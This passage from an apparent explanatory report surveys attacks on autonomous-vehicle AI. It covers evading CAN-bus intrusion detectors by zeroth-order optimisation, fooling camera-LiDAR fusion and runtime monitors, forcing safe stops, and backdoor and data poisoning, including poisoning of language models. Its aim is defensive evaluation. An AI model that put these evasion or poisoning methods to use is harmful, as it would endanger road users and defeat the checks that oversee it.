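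The findings on false alarms also conflict. Aloraini and colleagues found that making normal messages look malicious was particularly effective, but in Hossain and Moriano's tests, no detector flagged more than 1.8% of the altered normal messages. The difference may come from the data or from how much each team allowed the messages to change.

### Would the bus accept the altered message?

Altering the numbers in a CAN message may make it unusable, whereas a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph. To work as a disguised attack, the altered message needs a valid format and an identifier and length that some control unit expects, and it must still do the harm the attacker wanted.

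Zenden and colleagues built some of these limits into their tests. A message needs a low identifier to flood the bus, so they let the program raise the identifier no higher than 7. For attacks meant to make one particular unit malfunction, they changed only the data and left the identifier and timing alone. Hossain and Moriano kept the identifier and length fixed and rounded every altered byte to a whole number between 0 and 255. For one type of attack, no altered message met their conditions, so they could not report a miss rate for it.

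Neither approach ensures that an altered message still does harm. If a byte holds the speed shown on the dashboard, changing it from 250 to 245 makes little difference. But if one bit of a byte switches a light on, changing that byte by 1 could undo the attack. Hossain and Moriano say they do not claim that the altered messages keep their meaning. In 2023 Longari's team had to assume that flipping a few bits would barely change a message's effect, and acknowledged that this is not always true.

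Some of the reported successful attacks might therefore fail in a real car. The 2023 tests by Longari and colleagues support this, since the constraints of the car's network severely limited what the attacker could do. None of these studies sent evasive messages to a moving car, so it is still unknown how many of the attacks would work in one.

### Making the attack slower

The usual defence is adversarial training. Zenden and colleagues found that retraining on altered messages made the effect of their attack almost negligible. But they tested the retrained detectors with messages altered in the same way as the training examples, and left attacks on the retrained models for later work. Retraining also slightly increased one detector's false alarms.

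Barletta and colleagues propose an additional measure called "Defensive Trustworthy AI". They look for a setting that developers can choose in advance to support robustness and security, two properties of trustworthy AI, and their candidate is the number of trees in the detector. If a detector with more trees takes longer to attack, defenders have more time to find the intruder. The paper is for military and civilian teams that might face simultaneous attacks on a car's network and its sign recogniser, but the experiment covers only the network.

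The attack they used is zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which other researchers first developed for images. It does not need to see the inside of the model. Instead, it estimates the gradient by changing one input number slightly in each direction and comparing the model's scores:

*gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h*

Here *f* is the score the attacker wants to lower, *x* is the message, *h* is the size of the trial change, and *eᵢ* means that only the *i*-th number changes. The program moves that number in whichever direction lowers the score, then does the same with other numbers.

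Barletta and colleagues set *h* to 0.2 instead of the software's default of 0.0001 because they assumed an attacker would want results quickly. A larger *h* also works better against decision trees. A tree's output changes only when an input value crosses a threshold, so two nearly identical messages usually get the same score, and the attacker can't tell which way to change the message.

The attack needs many queries, and the model has to run all its trees for each one. As a rough approximation:

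*attack time ≈ N × q × K × t*

where *N* is the number of messages to disguise, *q* the queries per message, *K* the number of trees and *t* the time to run one tree. This would explain why the attack time grew in a straight line with the number of trees for the random forest and for gradient boosting. XGBoost showed no such steady relationship.

The team used OTIDS, a public dataset of CAN messages. They trained each detector on 60% of the messages and estimated how long the attack would take to alter another 20% (92,270 messages). They ran the experiments on a desktop computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 2600 processor and 16 GB of memory. For the two models whose attack time rose steadily, they also measured how long retraining took.

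| Model | Trees or rounds | Estimated attack time | Time per message | Longest retraining time, at 105 trees or rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 81 | 31 hours | 1.2 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Gradient boosting | 80 | 2 hours | 0.08 seconds | 670 seconds |
| XGBoost | 80 | 9 hours | 0.35 seconds | Not measured |

Barletta and colleagues recommend the random forest, which takes a long time to attack and is quick to retrain. They argue that this gives a security team time to detect the intrusion and respond, and that retraining can finish well before the attacker does. Using their own judgement rather than measurements, they rate the benefit of the delay as "very high" for detection and response but only "high" for prevention, because a deterrent does not rule out an attack.

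### What 31 hours would protect

The 31 hours covers disguising all 92,270 messages, but an attacker may need far fewer. At 1.2 seconds each, 100 messages take about two minutes and 1,000 take about 20 minutes. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the attacker could expect the first success after about two minutes.

The estimate is also uncertain because the team ran each attack for about five minutes and extrapolated. For the forest with 81 trees, five minutes covered only about 250 messages, or 0.3% of the total. An attacker could also divide the work between several computers, because each message can be disguised independently when the detector judges messages one at a time.

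The comparison with retraining leaves out a large part of the defender's work. The 150 seconds cover only the training run, which uses the altered messages as part of its data. The defender has to create those messages first, which the team estimates would take 31 hours with the same attack on the same computer. A manufacturer could sensibly do this before selling the car, but then the retraining would no longer need to be faster than an intruder.

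The experiment did not measure how often the altered messages fooled the detector or how long the attack takes after retraining. The team left out the success rate because its 2024 study had already covered the damage from ZOO, and it lists the attack time after retraining as future work. Both figures matter more than the time for one pass through the dataset, because a model can take a long time to attack and still be fooled, and the 2024 results suggest that these models often are.

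Adding trees also slows down the defender, because the detector has to run the same *K* trees for every message on the bus. Doubling their number roughly doubles the work for both sides, but the carmaker has to do that work on a small computer in every vehicle, while the attacker can use a desktop or rent something faster. Part of the forest's apparent advantage may also come from the software. Gradient boosting with about as many rounds took only a fifteenth of the time, and a more efficient program for running forests might remove much of the difference.

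A delay of 31 hours makes the attack take more than a day, which adds one point on the ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility scale. It might add none, since breaking into a control unit could already take longer than a day. If the attack time kept rising linearly with the number of trees, the forest would need about 440 trees to push the attack past a week and add another three points. The detector would then take more than five times as long to process each message.

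ZOO also needs access to the detector's outputs, but Aloraini and colleagues note that detectors in cars usually give an attacker no feedback. Barletta and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks into the detector itself or into a unit that receives its output. Someone who controls the detector could probably switch it off or copy it, and would have little reason to spend 31 hours fooling it.

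An attacker who can only read the detector's output would have to send every query as a message on the bus, and many of the early ones would trigger the alarm. This is a more serious obstacle than the number of trees. Delaying the attacker could help, because each extra query gives the defenders another chance to notice. But the attacker can avoid these queries by working on a substitute model, as Aloraini's team did. In Hossain and Moriano's tests, messages designed for a neural network got past a random forest without any queries to the forest, so this kind of delay would not have helped.

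It is also unclear how many of the 92,270 altered messages a car would accept. Barletta and colleagues do not describe a step that keeps identifiers fixed or rounds bytes to whole numbers. If many of the messages are unusable, a real attack would take longer than they estimate, which would support their argument. But the time would then depend on the network's rules at least as much as on the number of trees.

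The team acknowledges that it tested only one attack, with one group of settings, on one dataset, and plans to try others. In the 2026 study by Barletta and colleagues, the two attacks did about the same damage but took very different amounts of time, and the researchers judged Boundary the more suitable. An attacker would choose the fastest method that works, so the time measured for any one method is at best an upper limit on the protection.

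A more informative test would measure the time until the first harmful message gets through, on the car's own hardware, after retraining, and with the fastest known attack. The number of trees might still slow an attacker a little, but on present evidence developers should choose it for detection accuracy and running time, and treat any delay as a small bonus.

### Changing the network

CAN does not verify who sent a message, so a detector has to infer whether the message is genuine. CAN XL, a newer version of the network, adds security features that could in principle make some of this inference unnecessary. It also carries larger messages at higher speed, and engineers expect it to become the main network for driver assistance.

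The standard's basic rules are not yet secure, however. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws, which researchers confirmed on commercial hardware and demonstrated on a test setup that imitates a vehicle network. The core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions. An attacker who already controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, send different information to different systems, or take another computer offline. The study does not show a way to break into the vehicle.

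Several of these attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on classic CAN. A detector trained on today's recordings may therefore have even less information for detecting them. Few production vehicles use CAN XL so far, so the industry has time to correct the standard before manufacturers build it into cars that stay on the road for a decade or more. One manufacturer has already fixed faults in its device.

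The researchers propose changes to the CAN XL rules, along with message authentication and systems that detect unusual activity. With authentication, the sender attaches a code that only a holder of the right secret key can produce. An attacker who took over the radio could then no longer forge a message from the brakes, however well its bytes were disguised. But a compromised brake controller would still hold its own key and could send false readings with a valid code, so the detector would still be needed, though it would have less to catch.

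## Can sensor redundancy and runtime checks contain a fooled model?

Neither training nor proofs can yet guarantee that a car's recogniser or intrusion detector will resist an attack, so engineers also plan for the model to be wrong. They add other sensors, checks that run while the car drives, and a fallback such as slowing down or stopping. These safeguards work well against random faults, but an attacker can target several of them at once or trigger the fallback to stop the car.

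### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose a camera channel and a LiDAR channel each miss one object in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects an object. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same object is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

In practice some misses share a cause, such as fog or an object with an unusual shape. Reliability engineers write *β* for the share of each channel's misses that come from a cause affecting both. If each channel has a miss rate of *q*:

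*joint miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)²*

With *q* = 0.001 and *β* = 5%, shared causes contribute 50 misses in a million and independent ones about 0.9. The pair's miss rate is therefore about 50 times the product of the two channels' individual rates. A third channel with the same shared causes would barely help, because the 50 misses from those causes would remain.

The rule for combining the channels also matters. If the car brakes when either channel detects something, an attacker needs to fool only one to make it brake for nothing. If it brakes only when both agree, the attacker needs to fool only one to hide a real object, and the ordinary miss rate rises to about two in 1,000. With three channels and a rule that two must agree, an attacker must fool two of them to cause false braking or hide an object.

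All these figures describe faults that arise without an attacker searching for them. An attacker who finds an object that both channels miss has in effect set *β* to 1 for that object, and *q* is then the miss rate the attack causes.

### Hiding from camera and LiDAR at once

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture of the road. Early fusion merges raw data or features before the software looks for objects, and late fusion compares the finished detections. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined fusion. In another review, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization, and researchers had tested only four of them against fused sensors. Most published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a car that has both a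 camera and LiDAR.

The usual argument for fusion as a defence was that an attacker could not fool every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, were the first to challenge this argument for vehicle perception. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so LiDAR hardly registers it. Cao, Wang and colleagues changed the shape instead, which alters both the camera image and the LiDAR points. Using full knowledge of the detection software, they searched for a shape that would stop both sensors' networks from recognising a traffic cone or another object.

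On recorded scenes, the fusion software of two open-source driving systems failed to detect the objects more than 90% of the time. About 75% of attacks still worked on fusion software they were not designed for. A LiDAR on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames, but the physical test of camera and LiDAR together was done only in miniature. In a simulator, a car running the Apollo driving system hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

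An attacker may be able to fool a system that combines camera and LiDAR by interfering with only the LiDAR. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 attack that used only false LiDAR points and defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including ones that fused camera and LiDAR. A camera image shows an object's direction but not directly its distance, so if the attacker places the false points on the same line of sight as a real car, the points appear consistent with the image.

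Cao's team needed the software's internal details, but in *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used only the detectors' outputs and confidence scores. A language model repeatedly edited details in a text description of a pedestrian, such as the clothing or a bag, and a generator turned each description into a 3D figure. The researchers inserted each figure into recorded street scenes, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car, and kept the edits that lowered the scores of both a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR fusion detector.

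The last column of the table multiplies the two individual miss rates, to give the joint rate that independence would predict.

| Inserted pedestrian | Camera detector missed | Fusion detector missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Random edits | 14.1% | 35.0% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| Attack on the camera detector | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% | 17.9% |
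| Attack on the fusion detector | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Attack on both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% | 65.3% |

Redundancy still helped when the attack targeted one detector, since the other usually found the pedestrian. An attack on both raised the joint miss rate from 1% to 64%. This attack made each detector fail most of the time, so both could often fail together even if they failed for different internal reasons. Random edits produced almost three times as many joint misses as would be expected if the detectors failed independently, probably because an odd-looking pedestrian is hard for both to detect.

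The experiment has several weaknesses. The fusion detector also uses the camera, so it is not independent of the camera detector. Even without an attack, it missed a fifth of the pedestrians at close range, which suggests that the software did not process the inserted figures quite as it would real people. Li and colleagues also designed a new figure for each of 50 recorded moments and turned it to four angles, whereas a figure on a real road would have to go undetected throughout the car's approach. The attack did carry over to other software, though. The joint miss rate was 53.7% with a different camera detector and 66.2% with a different fusion detector.

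Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested false objects by inserting matching image patches and LiDAR points into 400 recorded scenes, and the perception software accepted 342 of the phantoms (85.5%). This rate overstates the threat because the phantoms were copies of real cars and pedestrians from other scenes, so the software mostly did what it should do with such data. The researchers also didn't test the false LiDAR points without the image patch, so the result doesn't show how much the camera evidence contributed. The hard part of the attack, projecting both illusions onto the same spot within tens of milliseconds, remains untested.

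### When one sensor does most of the work

Fusion adds little redundancy if the software relies mainly on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five fusion models by corrupting the input of one sensor at a time. For one object detector, strong blur on the front camera cut a standard accuracy score from 0.473 to 0.354 (25%). In a separate test, removing 70% of the radar points cut the score by only 3%. Blurring the image raised the error of a model that estimates distances to about five times its usual level.

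The 3% probably reflects how little the model uses the radar. The model first proposes objects from the image and then keeps only the radar points that match them, so the radar can't reveal an object that the camera has missed. A manufacturer could still present the 3% as proof that the car resists radar attacks. A test of redundancy should therefore remove each sensor in turn and check whether the car still detects the objects it needs to.

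### Checking against the previous moment

Real objects do not vanish or change type between video frames, so software can smooth over brief mistakes by comparing each frame with the ones before it. A tracker usually does this with a Kalman filter, which predicts where each known object should appear next, and a matching algorithm, which pairs the predictions with the new detections.

*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) tested whether tracking also corrects detection errors caused deliberately. The study combined four trackers with two object detectors in the CARLA simulator and altered the images to fool only the detectors. The attack defeated the trackers too. With one detector, a standard tracking score fell below zero, meaning the errors outnumbered the real objects. The trackers were largely unaffected in the first frames, when few false objects had appeared, so they delayed the damage but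 did not prevent it.

Losing sight of the car ahead can be dangerous even if it lasts only a short time. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway runs in which the car ahead vanished from the software's view for more than 0.4 seconds. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the car ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. A controller that kept tracking the vanished car for a second or two might have avoided some of these crashes, but it would also keep tracking phantom objects for longer.

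An object's sudden disappearance can serve as an alarm. One version of *AdROD* switches on a stronger set of detectors when a tracked object vanishes, which adds only about 3% to the computing load. At 20 to 30 km/h, the car missed almost no stops. At 40 km/h, with only 5 to 10 images processed per second, it missed more because the tracker had less time to register the sign before it vanished. The alarm may also fail to trigger if the patch already works when the sign first comes into view, because the tracker never registers the sign.

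Attackers can also exploit the tracker's rules. In recorded data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and discarded the car's history, so the software could no longer predict where the car would go. This was one demonstration with one tracker, but two widely used open-source driving systems also consider an object's type when matching detections.

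### Inputs unlike the training data

A model often gives a confident answer to an image unlike anything in its training data. An out-of-distribution detector looks for such images. It typically reduces each image to a short list of features and raises an alarm if these lie more than a set distance from the features of the training images. The "safety cage" of the SMIRK emergency brake works this way. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a related monitor that learns readable rules for when perception is untrustworthy, so engineers can check why it raised an alarm.

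These detectors are better at detecting snow or a dirty lens than a careful attack. *AD²* tested the approach on three attacks: blur, which an attacker can cause by aiming sound at a camera's stabiliser; coloured strips from electromagnetic interference; and faint digital changes that create ghost objects. The blurred images were partly distinct from normal ones, but the other two kinds lay in the middle of the normal data. One such detector caught every blurred image but also labelled more than 99% of normal images as attacks.

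An attacker can also design an input to look familiar. Li's team did so by keeping each figure's 3D shape close to those in a bank of 71,073 real pedestrians. This constraint and a related limit on size reduced the rate at which the attack fooled both detectors by about a fifth, from 80.4% to 64.0%. The team measured only the distance from normal shapes and did not run an alarm, so evading a good one may lower the attack's success rate further.

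### False alarms per hour

*AD²* proposes a detector that looks for contradictions between images rather than unfamiliar ones. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and each frame with the previous one. In simulation it caught all 2,670 attacked samples and raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal ones. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, so most of the delay would come from the 50-millisecond wait for the next image.

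The detector had trained on the same three attacks, though, so the test does not show how well it would detect others. The attackers also knew nothing about the detector. The researchers argue that an attack adapted to evade it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which is plausible for the sound and electromagnetic attacks but less so for the digital one. They did not connect the detector to a car's brakes, so its effect on crashes is unknown.

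False alarms are as serious a problem here as on the CAN bus. CyberDet, a rival detector in the same comparison, judged 97.5% of normal images correctly and wrongly flagged 2.5%. At 20 images a second, a car processes 72,000 an hour, so:

*72,000 × 0.025 = 1,800 false alarms per hour*

If the car braked at each alarm, it would brake for no reason every two seconds.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one an hour if the errors were independent, and would add only a tenth of a second of delay. Real errors tend to come in runs, for example while the car drives towards a low sun, so the true rate would be higher. The rule would also miss attacks on isolated frames, and *AD²* found that blurring about two images a second was enough to make one driving model crash or break traffic rules.

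Even zero false alarms in 1,780 samples is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. With 95% confidence, it rules out only rates above about 0.17%, and a rate just below that would still mean about 120 unneeded interventions an hour. To show that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours of representative driving without one.

Driving scenes are also harder than many test scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested three published consistency detectors on cameras that follow a single target. The detectors raised few false alarms and often caught the study's basic attack. One had a lower false-alarm rate than in its designers' tests, which used traffic scenes, and the researchers attributed the difference to the simpler scenes in their own study.

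### Simple rules and a separate brake

A rule-based safety monitor checks the car's planned actions without changing the neural network. Engineers can read and test its rules, which is its main advantage over a second network. How well it protects the car depends on where it gets its information.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested several such measures in simulation with OpenPilot. They changed the network's outputs by amounts that earlier patch attacks had achieved, for example by making the car ahead seem farther away, rather than displaying real patches.

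Their emergency brake calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. It starts braking when this time, in seconds, falls below the car's own speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. For a car travelling at 50 mph behind one at 30 mph, the threshold is 5.9 seconds, or a gap of about 53 metres. If the brake uses the fooled network's distance, and the attack adds 38 metres to it, braking starts at a real gap of about 15 metres. If it uses its own radar instead, braking starts at about 53 metres. Chen and colleagues found that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking.

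Another rule blocked any command to accelerate by more than 2 m/s² or brake by more than 3.5 m/s². This keeps a fooled model from braking hard without cause. But a car at 50 mph needs about 71 metres to stop at 3.5 m/s² and only about 25 metres in a full emergency stop, so the rule must not apply to the emergency brake. The team gave the emergency brake the highest priority, but still concluded that conflicts between safety features need more work.

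The simulation also included a driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 mph travels 56 metres. Simple measures and driver intervention appeared to prevent more accidents than one learned defence. Attacks on steering were harder to counter, and only very alert drivers did much better.

A cautious monitor can also make a vehicle drive worse when nobody is attacking. *AD²* compared two driving models, one of which has a rule-based safety controller. That model generally lost less of its driving score under attack, but without an attack it completed only 74% of the route before time ran out, because it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops. The comparison is rough, since the models differ in other ways and some attacked runs scored higher than the normal run.

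*Dual Stress* (2026) took 85 simulated scenarios in which a monitor had raised an alarm and repeated them with full braking from the moment of the alarm. Braking avoided the collision in 82 of them (96.5%). The researchers had not yet compared this with equally hard braking at moments without an alarm, so part of the benefit may come simply from braking. The tests included delayed and noisy measurements, but not an attacker trying to suppress the alarms.

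### The safe stop as a target

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a safe fallback. It can slow down, switch to a backup model, hand control to a driver, stop in its lane or pull over. Some new vehicle rules require a fallback, but engineers must choose the right one for each situation, because a stop that is safe in a car park can be deadly in a tunnel.

Switching to a backup can avoid an emergency stop. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a small-scale vehicle that checks its software against a stored digital fingerprint. The vehicle detected a malicious update within 0.03 seconds. In a driving test, the backup perception software took over without an emergency stop, and the vehicle still halted at a stop sign. But the check detects only changes to the software, so it would miss an attack that uses a sticker. The sticker might also fool the backup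 if both models learned from similar data.

An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback. A stationary car can block a junction or trap its passengers, and Cao's team pointed out that even a perfect emergency stop does not protect a car from being hit by the traffic behind it. Zhang and colleagues traced how an attacker could force such a stop with false LiDAR points. A phantom object less than five metres away is difficult to create, because a real object at that distance returns a dense cloud of points. But if the attacker maintains a moving phantom at medium range over many frames, the tracker accepts it, the prediction software projects its path across the car's, and the planner brakes hard.

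An attacker may be able to use ordinary objects instead of a phantom in the road. Zhang's team describes earlier research in which carefully placed objects made a planner brake or take a detour. They also suggest that a series of different attacks could hold a car at a junction indefinitely, though nobody has demonstrated this.

A good attack detector can make it easier for an attacker to force a car to stop. If the car stops whenever it detects blur, an attacker can stop it by blurring the camera image with a loudspeaker, without causing it to misread anything. A better detector makes this attack more reliable. Security tests should therefore count how often an attacker can force a stop as well as how often the car hits something.

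An attacker gains less from a graded response. Zhou and colleagues, in their camera-radar study, recommend estimating each sensor's current reliability and shifting to the others when one fails. The car could then slow down and continue without its blurred camera. But in the example where two channels each miss one object in 1,000, ignoring the camera raises the miss rate from 1–51 per million objects to 1,000 per million. An attacker could blind one sensor for this reason and then attack the other, so the car should drive slowly in this state, and only until it reaches a safe place to stop.

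## How are training data, suppliers and software updates secured?

An attacker can tamper with a model before the car leaves the factory or through a later update. Carmakers buy images, labels and trained models from other firms, and they rely on records, signatures and contracts to secure this supply chain. These measures help establish where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but they can't rule out hidden behaviour.

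### How a model learns a hidden trigger

To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, with a wrong answer. If these examples make up a share *p* of the data, training minimises:

*(1 − p) × (average loss on clean examples) + p × (average loss on triggered examples, with the attacker's labels)*

A large network can learn both the normal task from the clean training examples and an exception from the poisoned ones. An ordinary test measures only the normal task, so a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

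Even a large test can miss the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance on one sign in a million, a test with 100,000 images has about a 10% chance of including it, and the resulting error would be hard to notice among the 1,000 that a 99% accurate model makes anyway.

*BadNets* (2017), an early study of such backdoors, tested them on a detector for US traffic signs. The researchers added small stickers to stop signs in the training images and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained detector then misclassified 90% to 94% of the marked stop signs, depending on the sticker. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unaltered images. It also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

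### Backdoors in newer driving models

Later triggers look more natural. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add mud or a traffic cone to 10% of the training images, and changed the lane labels to match the attack. The trigger could make the detected lanes disappear, shift sideways or rotate. With real cones on closed roads, the attack had a 57% success rate over 100 images. The tests did not have a car steer by the detected lanes, so the effect on driving is unknown.

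An attacker may be able to poison training data without changing any labels. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) added a small cluster of LiDAR points to recorded cars and kept the correct label, "car". The detector learned to associate the cluster with cars, and often reported a car when the same cluster appeared on a pedestrian or cyclist. Altering 0.5% of the training data gave a 73% success rate. *Mirage* used only recorded data and did not build a physical object that produces these points.

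In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop so that a second network can plan the car's path. In 5% of the training clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the next four unchanged, so the rider seemed to vanish. In tests with such a rider, the model predicted a clear road and the planner failed to slow down 86.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% without poisoning. A rider in blue set off the failure in 24.6% of tests. Because the trigger is an ordinary road user, this backdoor could endanger people even when no attacker is nearby. They tested one system on recorded video rather than in closed-loop driving.

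A trigger can also combine several signals. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, trained a vision-language model to respond to graffiti together with an instruction in Chinese instead of English. An attacker outside the car would find it hard to control the language of the instruction. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the way nearby cars move, so there is no unusual object or marking for an inspector to find.

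| Study | Model | Training data altered | Success with the trigger | Performance on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Traffic-sign detector | Not stated for signs | 90–94% | From 2.9 points lower to 0.2 higher |
| Liao and colleagues | Four lane detectors | 10% | 67–76% on city roads, 81–95% on highways | 0.1 to 3.1 points lower |
| Parsons and Li | LiDAR object detector | 0.5% | 73% | Close to the honest model |
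| Shuai and colleagues | World model and planner | 5% | 86% | No loss |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Vision-language model | 10% | 90% | Higher on most measures |

These success rates can't be used to rank the models, because each team defined success differently.

Object detectors can be harder to poison reliably. In *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), an earlier attack made detectors report the false label for almost every marked object, but they still reported the true label as well in 45% to 76% of cases. The team's own method, which controls the training process instead of only the data, cut that share to about 3% or less. However, it lowered one of three detectors' standard accuracy score on clean images from 50.4 to about 44.5, a drop that a buyer who knew the normal score could notice. A dishonest company that trains the detector may therefore be a greater danger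 than one that supplies some of the images.

### How much poisoned data is enough?

The percentage of training data that is poisoned can be a misleading measure of risk. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs testing a different attack on one language model. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however small the clean dataset was, and success became common at about 1,000.

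The world-model experiment used 28,130 training clips, so the poisoned 5% was about 1,400 clips. If the number of poisoned clips matters more than their share for driving models too, 1,400 might be enough even in a collection of 100 million, where they would make up 0.0014%. None of these studies tested this. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that the success of one object-detector backdoor levelled off once poisoned images exceeded 0.9% of the data, but it doesn't separate the effect of share from that of number. Until a study does, carmakers shouldn't assume that a huge dataset makes poisoning less effective.

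### Checking the data and the people who label it

Under the principle of traceability, developers should record where a model's training data came from. The record for each image should include its source, date, place, later edits and the person who labelled it. It can also include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator can then detect later tampering, find everything a suspect supplier contributed, and retrain the model without it. But a hash can't reveal poisoning that happened before it was calculated. If an attacker put an object on parked cars and a survey vehicle photographed them, the images would be poisoned even though their records were complete and accurate.

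Carmakers can check labelling contractors by having a second person relabel a random sample. If a contractor falsifies 0.5% of the labels, a check of 1,000 images has a 99.3% chance of including at least one false label. Honest labellers also make mistakes, so to tell sabotage from carelessness the checker should look for patterns, such as several wrong labels on signs with the same sticker. Relabelling would not expose the LiDAR attack by Parsons and Li, because all its labels are correct. Parsons and Li expect carmakers that collect and label their own data to control the labels tightly, which leaves the recorded scenes as the easier target.

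Software can also search for poisoned images. A detector in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) correctly classified more than 99% of sign images as clean or poisoned, but half of the images in both training and testing were poisoned. Suppose the same detector checked 39,209 images, of which 0.5% were poisoned. With an error rate of 0.89% for both kinds, it would flag about 194 of the 196 poisoned images and about 347 clean ones, few enough for people to review. Triggers that the detector has not learned to recognise are a greater problem. When Liao and colleagues prompted a general vision-language model to look for anomalies, it detected them in 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud.

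### Models from outside suppliers

Developers often adapt a model that someone else has trained, and a backdoor in that model can survive the retraining. *BadNets* retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, slightly better than an equivalent network without the backdoor, but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. When Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data, the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Removing most of the neurons in one layer cut the rate to 16% but left the detector almost useless on clean roads.

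Some scanners examine the model itself, for instance by searching for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards the same label. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested scanners on attacks that used as little poisoned data as possible while succeeding about 90% of the time. The scanners did worse than in the papers that introduced them, which used much more poisoned data. A scanner that looks for small patterns would probably also miss a trigger such as a delivery rider or a sequence of car movements. A clean scan is therefore some evidence against the simpler backdoors, but not against backdoors in general.

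A carmaker can prevent a supplier from manipulating the training process by training the final model in-house on recorded data. This is expensive, and it doesn't help if the data were already poisoned.

### Component lists, signatures and contracts

An AI bill of materials lists everything that went into a model, including datasets, pre-trained parts and software libraries, along with their versions and suppliers. Two widely used formats for software component lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe models and datasets. The list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a public dataset is found to contain poisoned images, a carmaker with good lists can identify the affected cars in minutes. The list can't reveal undiscovered problems, and it is only as complete as the information from suppliers. For a pre-trained model, it may include a name and version but nothing about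 the original training data.

A digital signature protects the finished model file from tampering. The developer calculates the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and the car uses the matching public key to check both the signature and the file. If anyone changes even one parameter after signing, the check fails. But the signature doesn't show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. A carmaker that unknowingly trained on poisoned images would sign the backdoored model, and every car would accept it. An attacker who stole the secret key could also sign a malicious model that cars would accept.

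Contracts cover some of what technical checks miss. ISO/SAE 21434 expects a carmaker and its supplier to agree who is responsible for which security work. A contract for a model could require the supplier to keep training records, allow audits, report break-ins promptly, get permission before passing data labelling to another firm, and provide fixes for as long as the cars are in use. These terms don't detect attacks by themselves, but they give investigators access to evidence and establish who has to pay. Companies may resist such openness. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, observes that organisations avoid sharing their threat models, mainly because doing so could expose weaknesses to attackers or competitors.

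Together, these practices support accountability better than security. After a failure, they can help establish who supplied what and who approved it. They also make tampering riskier for insiders and harder for outsiders, but a careful attacker can still poison the training data without failing any of the checks.

### Updating a model after sale

Over-the-air updates let a carmaker repair a whole fleet without a recall, but an attacker could use them to reach the same fleet. Signatures are the basic defence, but the car must also reject old versions, or an attacker could reinstall a genuine but outdated machine learning model with a known weakness. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, splits signing between two services and keeps the most important keys offline, so an attacker who takes over the online server can't sign new software.

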